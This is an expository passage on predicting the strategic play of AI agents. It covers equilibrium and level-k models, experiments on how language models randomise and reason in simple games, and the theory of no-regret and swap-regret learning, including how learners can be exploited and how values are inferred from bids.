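With every slack at zero, only the Nash mix satisfies all four constraints. With large slacks, every cell gets a probability of 1/4. If Row has no slack and Column has plenty, the model predicts Top with probability 0.58 and Left with probability 0.34. It also predicts that Column plays Left half the time when Row plays Top, but only one time in eight when Row plays Bottom. This dependence makes sense if something links the agents, such as a shared data feed or a recommendation from the platform, but it's hard to justify for unconnected agents who can't see each other's choices.

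| Model | What to estimate | When to prefer it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | Nothing beyond the payoffs | Opponents exploit patterns, and the agents can draw random numbers | An agent's mix shifts when only its own prize changes |
| Logit quantal response | One sensitivity, from choices at similar stakes | Choices vary, and costly mistakes are rare | The agent nearly always picks an action that does worse against the other's actual play |
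| Level-k or cognitive hierarchy | A level-0 rule, and the levels or their average | A first encounter without feedback | The estimated level changes from game to game |
| Correlated quantal response | One slack per action, from records of joint play | A shared signal links the agents | The fit gets worse on decisions left out of the fitting |

### What six AI models did in the game

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave this game to six language models. Three are open-weight models, which anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three are commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant", listed both players' earnings in dollars and labelled the actions with neutral letters. It included no instruction to maximise earnings or to randomise,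 and no money was paid.

Row's prize at Top-Left was 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. Each model played both roles. Each decision had 12 variants, covering every combination of three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and two listing orders. Foster collected 40 replies per variant from each open-weight model and 10 from each commercial one, each in a new conversation.

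With reasoning on (working through the decision in writing before answering), the models playing Row at a multiplier of 8 chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. The Nash prediction is 50 percent. In the 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt from which Foster took the game, 96 percent of people also chose Top. The table shows each model's choices at this multiplier, with and without a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

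| | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, no tool | Left, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% |

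If both players share one λ, the logit model can't reproduce the no-tool results. Its predicted probability of Top peaks at about 0.85, near λ = 1.2, and then falls toward one half. Separate values of λ for Row and Column would let it fit the results for some models, but not for Gemini or Qwen3.8. As Column, these two choose Left less than one time in eight, so Row would do better against them with Bottom, and no positive λ would make Row favour Top.

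The correlated model is further off. Its conditions always permit moving probability from Top-Left to Top-Right, or from Top-Right to Bottom-Right, until the two are equal. Since the model's prediction is the most even distribution its conditions allow, Top-Left gets no more probability than Top-Right, which gets no more than Bottom-Right. Top therefore gets at most two thirds, whatever the slacks.

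Level-k does better. A level-1 Row plays Top and a level-2 Column plays Right, and Gemini and Qwen3.8 played almost exactly this way. Their written reasoning mostly fits too. In the sample of replies that Foster read, Gemini as Row usually judged Left likely enough to make Top the better choice, and as Column it expected Row to try for the big prize. These two beliefs are inconsistent with each other, as they would be if it reasoned at different levels in the two roles. But Foster chose the categories after seeing the replies, and could read only summaries of the commercial models' reasoning.

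Some of the Column replies don't fit any level. When Haiku and Gemma chose Left in the sampled replies, they reasoned that both actions would earn them the same amount, and used the players' combined earnings to break the tie. If an agent cares even a little about the other player's earnings, the payoff table is wrong, and a better model of behaviour won't correct it.

Current models fail here in a different way from the models tested in 2023 and 2024. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects the older comparisons. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, against 37 percent for people. A forecaster shouldn't use these results to predict an agent running on a 2026 model. In all the replies from Gemma and Qwen3.8 that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then picked a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted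 that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

This also counts against Teo's own theory that on well-known games, models retrieve the textbook solution from their training text and so lack the biases of human players. The models shared the human bias even though matching pennies is one of the best-known games and some of Gemini's replies named Goeree or Holt. But Teo lets level-k count as the textbook solution where Nash equilibrium is implausible, which makes the theory hard to refute.

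### Labels, order and wording

An average can hide what an agent does. When the multiplier was 2, neither action had an advantage, and each reasoning model playing Row chose Top in about half of its replies. These shares resulted from the counterbalancing rather than from perfect mixing, because Foster listed each action first equally often and the models almost always chose whichever the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, and the other five did so in at least 96 percent of theirs. Nemotron's 46.9 percent for Left in the table has a similar origin, because as Column it chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies.

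The models were more sensitive to the order and lettering of the actions when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under this condition, Gemma chose the first-listed action 78 percent of the time. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. With reasoning on, these effects mostly disappeared when the payoffs favoured one action, but persisted when the model was indifferent or nearly so.

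The size of the stakes made little difference. Increasing the base prize tenfold changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 points, although the logit model with a fixed λ predicts a large change. The particular amount could still matter. When Gemma answered at once as Column at the multiplier of 8, it chose Left in 21 percent of replies at $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000. No theory of incentives explains a peak at $100, so Gemma seems to have responded to the number itself rather than to the amount of money it represented.

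A forecaster should therefore compare the variants before she pools them. If the live market will always list the agent's options in one order, she should test that order and give it the most weight. Pooling also hides how strongly the choices of agents on the same model are correlated. Two copies of Gemma playing Row at the multiplier of 2 look like two fair coins in the pooled data, but given the same prompt they always chose the same action. The listing order acted as a shared signal of the kind the correlated model requires.

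### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

A player can fail to play a mixed strategy because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the ones it picks. Foster tested only whether models could follow given probabilities, with no opponent and no prizes. Each prompt told the model to choose one action with a given probability and the other action otherwise, using one of nine values from 1/100 to 99/100. Unless the two actions had equal probabilities, the reasoning models almost always chose the one with the higher probability. Gemma and Qwen3.8 did so in all 3,840 of their replies.

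Showing a model its earlier choices didn't make its next ones random. When Gemma was supposed to choose an option one third of the time, it chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. An opponent who could see the earlier choices could often work out the next one. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, didn't solve the problem either. In the game, it pushed choices toward one half whatever the equilibrium was.

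The random number tool largely fixed this. Average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, roughly what sampling error alone would produce. In the game, the tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision, and its play became statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium. Gemma drew one in 98 percent of its decisions when the multiplier was 2, but in only 7 percent when the multiplier was 4 or 8, and at those higher multipliers it still went for the prize.

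Foster also estimated what an opponent could earn by learning a model's habits from half of its replies and playing against the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game. With the tool, it still earned about 4 to 14 percent more against four of the models, but had no statistically detectable gain against Haiku and Luna. The paragraph explaining the tool may itself have suggested randomising. A principal who already knows the right mix would be safer stating the probabilities in the prompt and supplying the tool.

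### Whether the correlated model predicts better

Zhao and colleagues tested their model on 12 two-by-two games that people had played in a 2008 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. They added 201,600 one-shot decisions by six OpenAI deployments. The main text describes the six as GPT-5.x, but the appendix lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each, so four of the six are from older generations. Each deployment had to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

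The team fitted the correlated model and the logit model to the observed frequencies and measured each model's misfit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Who played | Cases | Misfit, correlated model | Misfit, logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI against AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

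In games with three to seven actions per player, the correlated model fitted better in 111 of 147 cases and worse in 24. With three players, it fitted better in all 56 cases. Most of the cases where it fitted worse came from one five-action game. It also did badly in some games where play concentrated on one outcome. In a three-action game, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played one cell 98 to 99 percent of the time, and the logit model fitted better every time, because the correlated model chooses the most even distribution and so spreads probability over cells that nobody uses. For the same reason, the correlated model fails to predict Top in matching pennies.

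The people in these games never faced an AI. Zhao and colleagues built the mixed cases by multiplying the two sides' separate frequencies, so the choices are independent by construction and there is no correlation for a correlated model to explain. The AI agents in the two-by-two games also chose without seeing the other player's choice or any shared signal. The people had played 200 rounds, so their averages reflect a lot of learning, whereas the AI decisions were all first choices.

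The correlated model's overall lead in predicting AI play depends on one game. Without that game, the logit model's average misfit is slightly lower. Of the 12 games, the correlated model fit clearly better in five, the logit model in another five, and neither had a clear advantage in the remaining two.

The correlated model also has more freedom to fit the data. In a two-by-two game it has four slacks, more than the three numbers needed to describe the joint frequencies completely, while the logit model has only λ. A fairer comparison uses the version with a single slack for all players and actions. On the human games, its average misfit is 0.0072, compared with 0.0093 for the logit model and 0.0040 for the full version. It fits better than the logit model in six games and worse in five. So about two fifths of the improvement remains when both models have one parameter, and the rest comes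 from the extra slacks.

Those extra parameters may capture a real pattern in how people and agents choose, or they may be fitting noise. The study can't distinguish the two, because it scored every model on the data used to fit it. A forecaster would want to fit the slacks on some decisions and score them on others, ideally in another game. The slacks are hard to transfer, though, because each belongs to a particular action and a new game has different actions. A single λ can be transferred once she has matched the stakes. Until someone runs such a test, the correlated model's better fit isn't evidence that it predicts better.

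### How many steps an AI agent reasons

Level-k did well in matching pennies, but an agent's choice in that game reveals little about its level. Row players at levels 1, 2, 5 and 6 all play Top, so a forecaster who sees Top can't tell them apart. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built games in which each level picks a different action, at least up to level 9.

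In one of them, each of two players asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for the most, 70. A level-1 player asks for 68, which earns 92 against a request of 70. A level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

The experiment covered four such games and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, every model except Sonnet found the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet found it in only 41 to 54 percent, but its answer was almost always within one level. It computed each best response correctly but stopped one step early. This error began at about the level where the prompts switched from describing the opponent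 in words to giving a level number, so the wording could be the cause.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with fairly clean data, their accuracy ranged from less than 3 percent in a bargaining game to about 81–91 percent in the request game. They did better in trials where their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them, although this is only a correlation. An agent's level therefore depends on the game and on what the agent knows about its opponent. Today's models can reason ten steps deep when told to, but they may not do so against an unfamiliar opponent.

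Teo (2026) argues the opposite in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, that a model retrieves a fixed level according to its size and the kind of game. Teo tested an older family of models, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One test was a guessing game in which the winner comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. People's first guesses average about 37, and Teo cites an earlier study in which more capable models guessed around 18, between levels 2 and 3.

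The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested changed their depth of reasoning when the prompt changed the opponent, which is hard to reconcile with a level fixed by model size. A fixed level may still describe small or old models. For a current model, the forecaster should estimate the level by testing it with the same information about its opponent that it will have when deployed.

### From what an agent observes to what it does

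All of these models assume that a player forms a belief about the other side and then acts on it, perhaps with some noise. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined both steps inside three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The language models played repeated two-action games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained linear probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, from the language models' internal activity, and also asked the language models about these facts directly.

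In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. But the information inside the models became less accurate when a conclusion took several steps of inference, reflected the first and latest observations too strongly, and drifted away from correct probability updating as a game went on.

The model also often failed to act well on its beliefs. Playing optimally on the beliefs the probes recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Putting those beliefs into the prompt didn't consistently help, and some of the shortfall came from a bias toward particular action letters. The team trained the probes on the true answers, so they show the best information a simple decoder could extract from the model, and the model may never use it in that form when it chooses.

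When Zhang and Sarkar gave their models the opponent's level, the models' actions matched their stated beliefs much more closely. The two studies used different models and games, and Sobotka and colleagues' main prompt for repeated games required a single-letter reply, which left no room to reason in writing. But stated beliefs can mislead even when models do reason. When Zhang and Sarkar's models had to infer that an opponent was at level 0, they often stated its action correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. In those trials, a forecaster who asked the agent what it expected its rival to do and then computed the best response would have predicted the wrong action.

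## Predicting agents that adjust to past results

A pricing agent posts a price, sees what it earned and posts another, so over a month its first choice matters less than how it reacts to results. A forecaster rarely knows what rule an agent follows when it reacts, and a language-model agent may not follow any rule she could write down. The theory of online learning, which studies repeated decisions in an unpredictable environment, assumes only that over time the agent does about as well as some simple alternative would have done. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes this assumption as a kind of lower bound on rationality. A player who always best responds satisfies it, but so do simple algorithms that have no information about the other players' payoffs.

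### Regret and swap regret

Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff that action a would have earned in round i, and let aᵢ be the action the player actually took. Over n rounds,

Regret = max over a of (1/n) Σ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ)].

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the single best action in hindsight, if everyone else had moved as they did. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the payoffs are.

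In the two-price game, knowing that a seller has low regret is enough to forecast that it rarely prices high. Pricing low always earns at least 2 more than pricing high, so a seller that prices high in a share s of rounds has a regret of at least 2s. If its regret is 0.2, it priced high in at most 10 percent of rounds, however it chose its prices. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so a seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war has high regret even if doing so is more profitable. Proposed audits for collusion make use of this.

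Swap regret sets a harder standard. It allows a different replacement for each action, described by a function f:

Swap regret = max over f of (1/n) Σ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)].

Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie costs both players 6. Suppose the first player wins with scissors against paper in one round, loses with paper against scissors in the next, and the two players keep alternating this way. The first player averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or always playing scissors would have averaged less because of the ties, so the first player's regret is 0. But if it had played rock each time it played paper, and kept its scissors, it would have won every round and averaged 1, so its swap regret is 1.

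The distinction between having no regret and having no swap regret hardly matters when a player has only two actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that the gain from swapping both actions is then the sum of the gains from the two fixed actions, so a player with no regret also has no swap regret.

With more actions, players can have no regret and still make plainly bad choices. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) refers to known examples in which every player has negative regret while always using a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Hartline's game becomes such an example if each move gets a copy that works the same way but always earns 0.1 less. Two players who use only the copies, and who play the six combinations without a tie equally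 often, average −0.1. Any fixed move would have tied a third of the time and averaged −2 or worse, so their regret is well below zero. But each player could have earned 0.1 more in every round by using the original move, so their swap regret is at least 0.1.

### An algorithm without regret

Hartline shows that an obvious way to learn, playing whichever action has the highest total reward so far, can go very badly. Suppose that two actions, A and B, take turns giving a reward of 1, starting with B, and that the player breaks ties in favour of A. It picks A in the first round, when B gives the reward. B is now ahead, so the player switches to B just as the reward moves to A. The totals are then tied, so it returns to A and the pattern repeats. It earns nothing, while sticking to either action would have earned the reward half the time. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an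 opponent who can predict the player's next choice can make that choice earn nothing. This matters for language-model agents because the models in Foster's experiment mostly failed to randomise unless they had a random number tool and used it.

Exponential weights, a standard algorithm from the 1990s, avoids the problem by choosing at random in favour of what has worked:

P(a) = (1 + ε)^(U(a)/h) / Σ (1 + ε)^(U(b)/h).

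Here U(a) is the total payoff that action a would have earned in all earlier rounds, payoffs lie between 0 and h, and ε is the learning rate. The formula has the same form as the logit formula for a single decision, with past totals in place of expected payoffs.

With h = 1 and ε = 1, an action's weight doubles after each round in which it would have earned a payoff of 1. Suppose A would have earned 1 in each of the first two rounds and B in each of the next two.

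| Round | Action that pays 1 | Weights of A and B | Probability of A | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | B | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | B | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The algorithm's expected total payoff is 1.7, and playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the algorithm's regret is 0.3/4 = 0.075 per round.

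A smaller ε makes the algorithm steadier but slower. With k actions, its expected total is at least (1 − ε) times that of the best fixed action, minus (h/ε) ln k. The first loss is at most εh per round and the second is h ln k/(εn) per round. They are equal at ε = √(ln k / n), which gives the bound

expected regret ≤ 2h√(ln k / n).

For the two-price game, with payoffs up to 12, the bound falls to 0.2 after 10,000 rounds. A seller using exponential weights should therefore have priced high in at most about 10 percent of those rounds. With a grid of 21 prices, the bound is 11 percent of the maximum payoff after 1,000 rounds and 3.5 percent after 10,000.

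These figures assume that after each round the agent can work out what every other price would have earned. A seller that sees only its own profit has to experiment by trying every price now and then. It can still use exponential weights if it divides each observed payoff by the probability of choosing that price, which makes the estimates right on average. But the best bound Hartline gives for this case is 2.63h√(k ln k / n). For 21 prices, that is 66 percent of the maximum payoff after 1,000 rounds and 21 percent after 10,000. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the agent has market data before she assumes it has finished learning.

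Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. Each copy is responsible for the rounds in which the player uses that action, and it recommends a mix of actions. The player then finds a mix that gives every action the same probability whether the player draws from it once, or draws an action from it and then draws again from the mix recommended by that action's copy. Learning takes longer because each copy gets only a fraction of the play. The bound becomes 2h√(k ln k / n), or 16 percent of the maximum payoff for 21 prices after 10,000 rounds.

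### What happens to average play

Suppose that both players have zero regret over n rounds. Now imagine a mediator who picks one of those rounds at random and tells each player the action it took then. A player who follows the mediator earns its average payoff from the real play. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays a′ earns what that fixed action would have earned. Zero regret means that

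(1/n) Σ u(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1/n) Σ u(a′, bᵢ) for every a′,

where bᵢ is the other player's action in round i. So neither player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. A joint distribution of play with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

If the players also have zero swap regret, neither gains by replacing the action the mediator names with another, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Both results also hold approximately. For example, if each player's regret is at most 0.1, neither can gain more than 0.1 per round from a fixed deviation.

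Computer scientists often prefer these forecasts to Nash equilibrium because they are feasible. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every large two-player game in a reasonable time, so Hartline argues that agents who learn by simple rules can't generally reach one quickly either. Linear programming, a routine optimisation method, easily finds correlated equilibria of such games, and a forecaster can use it to calculate the lowest and highest average prices consistent with low regret. That range is sometimes too wide to be useful. In the two-price game with the undercutting fee, for example, both sellers always pricing high is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both always pricing low. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so low regret alone rules out neither outcome.

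The theorem also doesn't let her predict what will happen next. In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game, suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, and they take turns switching to the best response to each other's last move. The second player switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors and the first to rock. They are then back where they started, having passed through all six combinations without a tie, and the cycle repeats. The average over many rounds approaches an even mix of the six, which is a correlated equilibrium, but the players never stop switching. Two pricing agents could similarly produce a stable monthly average while their prices rise and fall every day. A forecast of the average is useful to an operator who cares about what buyers pay over a year, but it won't help a buyer decide whether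 to wait until tomorrow.

### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows that an agent is learning can exploit it. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy when the other player best responds to it. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a leader can earn about this much per round against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy every round, because the learner eventually finds its best response. The leader can earn more against some learners.

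The learners at risk are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind the best one. Exponential weights is mean-based. Hartline demonstrates the problem with a game that he takes from Deng and colleagues. With one small payoff set to 0.1, it looks like this, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
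| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down against Right. If it commits to Up with probability p, the learner's best response for p below 1/2 is Mid, and the leader gets −2. For p between 1/2 and 10/11 the best response is Right, and the leader gets 2 − 4p, which is negative. For p above 10/11 it is Left, and the leader gets 0. At p = 1/2 the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and even if it chooses Right, the leader gets only 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

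Now the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and Down for another 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end for Left, Mid, Right | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

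The leader earns 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as the payoff of 0.1 shrinks toward zero. A learner using exponential weights would shift gradually from one action to the next, but Deng and colleagues show that the leader still earns about 1 per round from any mean-based learner if the game is long enough. Mid is the learner's best response during the last 450 rounds, but its total is so low after the first half that it catches up only when the game is over.

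The learner doesn't look exploited when judged by regret, the usual measure. It earned 0 in total, and it would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, the best fixed actions, so its regret is zero. However, its swap regret is 0.45, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid whenever it played Right.

A learner that keeps its swap regret low can't be exploited this way, because it judges each action only by the rounds in which it used that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, and after one round of Down, Mid would already have done better than Right on that record. The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, a learner with low swap regret must nearly best respond to the leader's mix of actions in those rounds. The leader therefore can't average much more than the Stackelberg value in any group, or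 overall.

This protection may take a long time to take effect, though. Hartline gives a second game in which the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, from playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because any chance of Up makes Right the better response. But a learner that still tolerates a swap regret of 0.01 might play Left every time, and the leader would earn 1 per round. A forecaster can rely on low swap regret only if it is small relative to the learner's own stakes. In games with private information or several moves per round, even vanishing swap regret doesn't guarantee the protection.

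Sellers can profit from this kind of manipulation. Hartline reports that Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than it could get from the best fixed price. If a supplier knows how a purchasing agent learns, the forecaster should allow for the supplier offering attractive prices at first and raising them once the agent has had good results from buying there.

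### Several learners at once

The proof that low swap regret protects a learner covers one learner facing one leader. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) find that when an online marketplace's owner faces many sellers, each with its own learning algorithm, the sellers can be open to manipulation as a group even if each has no swap regret.

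In their example, the leader picks 0 or 1, and each of two learners earns 1 by matching it. The leader earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners run the same version of the Blum–Mansour algorithm, so they always have the same probability of playing 1, but they draw their actions independently. They disagree most often when that probability is 1/2, in which case they disagree half the time. If the leader commits to tossing a fair coin, runs of 0s and 1s push both learners in the same direction, and they agree more often than not. A biased coin pushes them further from 1/2. If the leader alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the counts of 0s and 1s stay nearly equal, both learners stay close to 1/2, and the leader earns almost 1/2 per round. The leader therefore earns more by alternating than by playing 1 with any fixed probability.

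The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round. The true advantage may be larger, but the example shows only that manipulation is possible, so an operator can't conclude from it that manipulation would be profitable on her platform.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that keep each learner's swap regret low and protect the group as long as every learner uses them, but the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that no fast method can work for all games unless there is a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. If the learners shared a private source of random numbers, the problem would reduce to the case of a single learner, but competing sellers may not trust one another enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

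### Inferring values from bids

Low regret can also serve to work backwards, from what an agent did to what it wanted. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, developed this method for advertising auctions, where bids change constantly and bidders may never reach an equilibrium. The method assumes that a bidder's value v for winning stays the same and that its regret per auction is at most some unknown number r. For each alternative bid z, let Δx(z) be the share of auctions the bidder won minus the share it would have won by always bidding z, and let Δp(z) be the same difference in average payments. Low regret then requires

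v·Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≥ −r for every z.

Each alternative bid gives one linear constraint on v and r. The pairs that satisfy all of them form the rationalizable set.

Suppose an agent can bid $2 or $5 for an advertising slot, and the winner pays its own bid. Over 100 auctions, a bid of $2 would have won 40 times and a bid of $5 would have won 80 times. The agent made each bid 50 times and won 20 auctions at $2 and 40 at $5. It therefore won 0.6 of the auctions and paid $2.40 per auction on average. Always bidding $2 would have won 0.4 and cost $0.80, and always bidding $5 would have won 0.8 and cost $4.00. The constraints are:

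- Against always bidding $2: 0.2v − 1.60 ≥ −r
- Against always bidding $5: −0.2v + 1.60 ≥ −r

Only v = $8 is consistent with zero regret. If the forecaster allows a regret of $0.20, any value from $7 to $9 fits.

Suppose instead that the agent faced the same rival bids but timed its own badly, winning 10 auctions at $2 and 40 at $5. The constraints become 0.1v − 1.40 ≥ −r and −0.3v + 1.80 ≥ −r. The value with the lowest regret is again $8, but the regret is now $0.60 per auction, because either fixed bid would have earned $2.40 per auction and the agent earned $1.80. When even the best-fitting value implies such a large loss, a forecaster should doubt that the agent had learned to bid, and should therefore doubt the $8 estimate too.

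Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions. Typical advertisers seemed to bid below their values, commonly by as much as 40 percent. In each advertiser's account, some listings had a minimum regret close to zero, but for a larger share it was far from zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning how to bid on them. The 40 percent figure depends on the low-regret assumption, so it is least reliable for those listings.

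*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied a simple version, which picks the value with the lowest regret, to 120 bidders. It gave a single value for all but one of them, though not necessarily the correct one. Hartline reports that a refined version, which treats values with lower regret as more likely, predicted better than classical models on several datasets from human experiments. In online advertising auctions, a related method was better than classical ones at predicting how bidders would respond to changes, such as a change in supply.

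When an AI agent places the bids, the method recovers the value that the agent acts on. This value may differ from what the slot is worth to the agent's principal, who can have good reasons to give the agent a false figure.

### Whether language models learn without regret

The first systematic test, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gave mixed results. Models of the GPT-4 generation made repeated decisions with full information about past payoffs. In most cases, including many in which payoffs changed arbitrarily, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round fell. When the models played repeated games against one another, their long-run play approached an equilibrium. But even GPT-4 failed to reduce its regret per round on some simple sequences of payoffs, and the team explicitly declined to say whether language models are no-regret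 learners. A no-regret algorithm has to succeed on every sequence, so good results on most sequences don't establish the worst-case guarantee, though they may be enough for a forecast in an ordinary market.

Park and Ozdaglar (2026) conclude from earlier studies, in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, that unmodified language models still explore too little, exploit what they know unreliably and adapt poorly when conditions change. Those studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for an agent running on a current model.

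*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how four models and 411 people played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 simple bots. The models played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, all since superseded, won more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the bots' patterns sooner. None of the players could exploit the most complex of the bots with fixed habits, and they did worse against bots that adapted to them. The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long history.

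The study doesn't measure regret, but it casts doubt on the simplest learning model. A bot that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move about equally often, so a mean-based learner would see three nearly equal totals and win about a third of the time. Players that do much better against such patterns must be using the order of past moves as well as the totals. The Up-and-Down plan is therefore an unreliable way to exploit them, though this doesn't rule out plans aimed at an agent that looks for patterns.

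Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. On games not used for fitting, the programs predicted better than a standard learning model from behavioural economics and at least about as well as a neural network. The simplest programs that fitted well all keep a running value for the player's own moves and a forecast of the opponent's moves. The program for people tracks only how often the opponent has made each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses an even larger table. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, since a program can predict well without describing the real process.

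Programs found for one of the three stronger models predicted the other two almost as well as the programs found for those two. The program found for people predicted every model significantly worse, even with refitted parameters. A learning model taken from human experiments is therefore a poor starting point for predicting AI agents, but one fitted to a different frontier model may be a reasonable one, at least in this game.

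### Learning with frozen weights

Exponential weights keeps updating its totals, but in most deployments a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay frozen. The agent can then learn only from the text in its context, the input it receives. Frozen weights don't rule out no-regret learning in principle. Park and Ozdaglar analysed a model with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from earlier in its input. They proved that some fixed weights make this layer choose actions in essentially the same way as exponential weights. They also proved that these weights are a stationary point of training the layer to reduce regret, meaning that such training would not change them further. A version with several attention units in parallel can carry out the Blum–Mansour algorithm in the same way. The proof for the simpler version assumes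 payoffs drawn independently from a normal distribution, and neither proof establishes that ordinary training leads a large language model to such weights.

Even a model that had learned such a rule would have it tuned to a particular number of rounds, because in the proofs the step size shrinks with the square root of the length of the training game. Exponential weights has the same problem if someone sets its learning rate for 100 rounds with 21 prices, which makes ε about 0.17, and then runs it for longer. The bound on its regret never falls below 17 percent of the maximum payoff, however long the market lasts.

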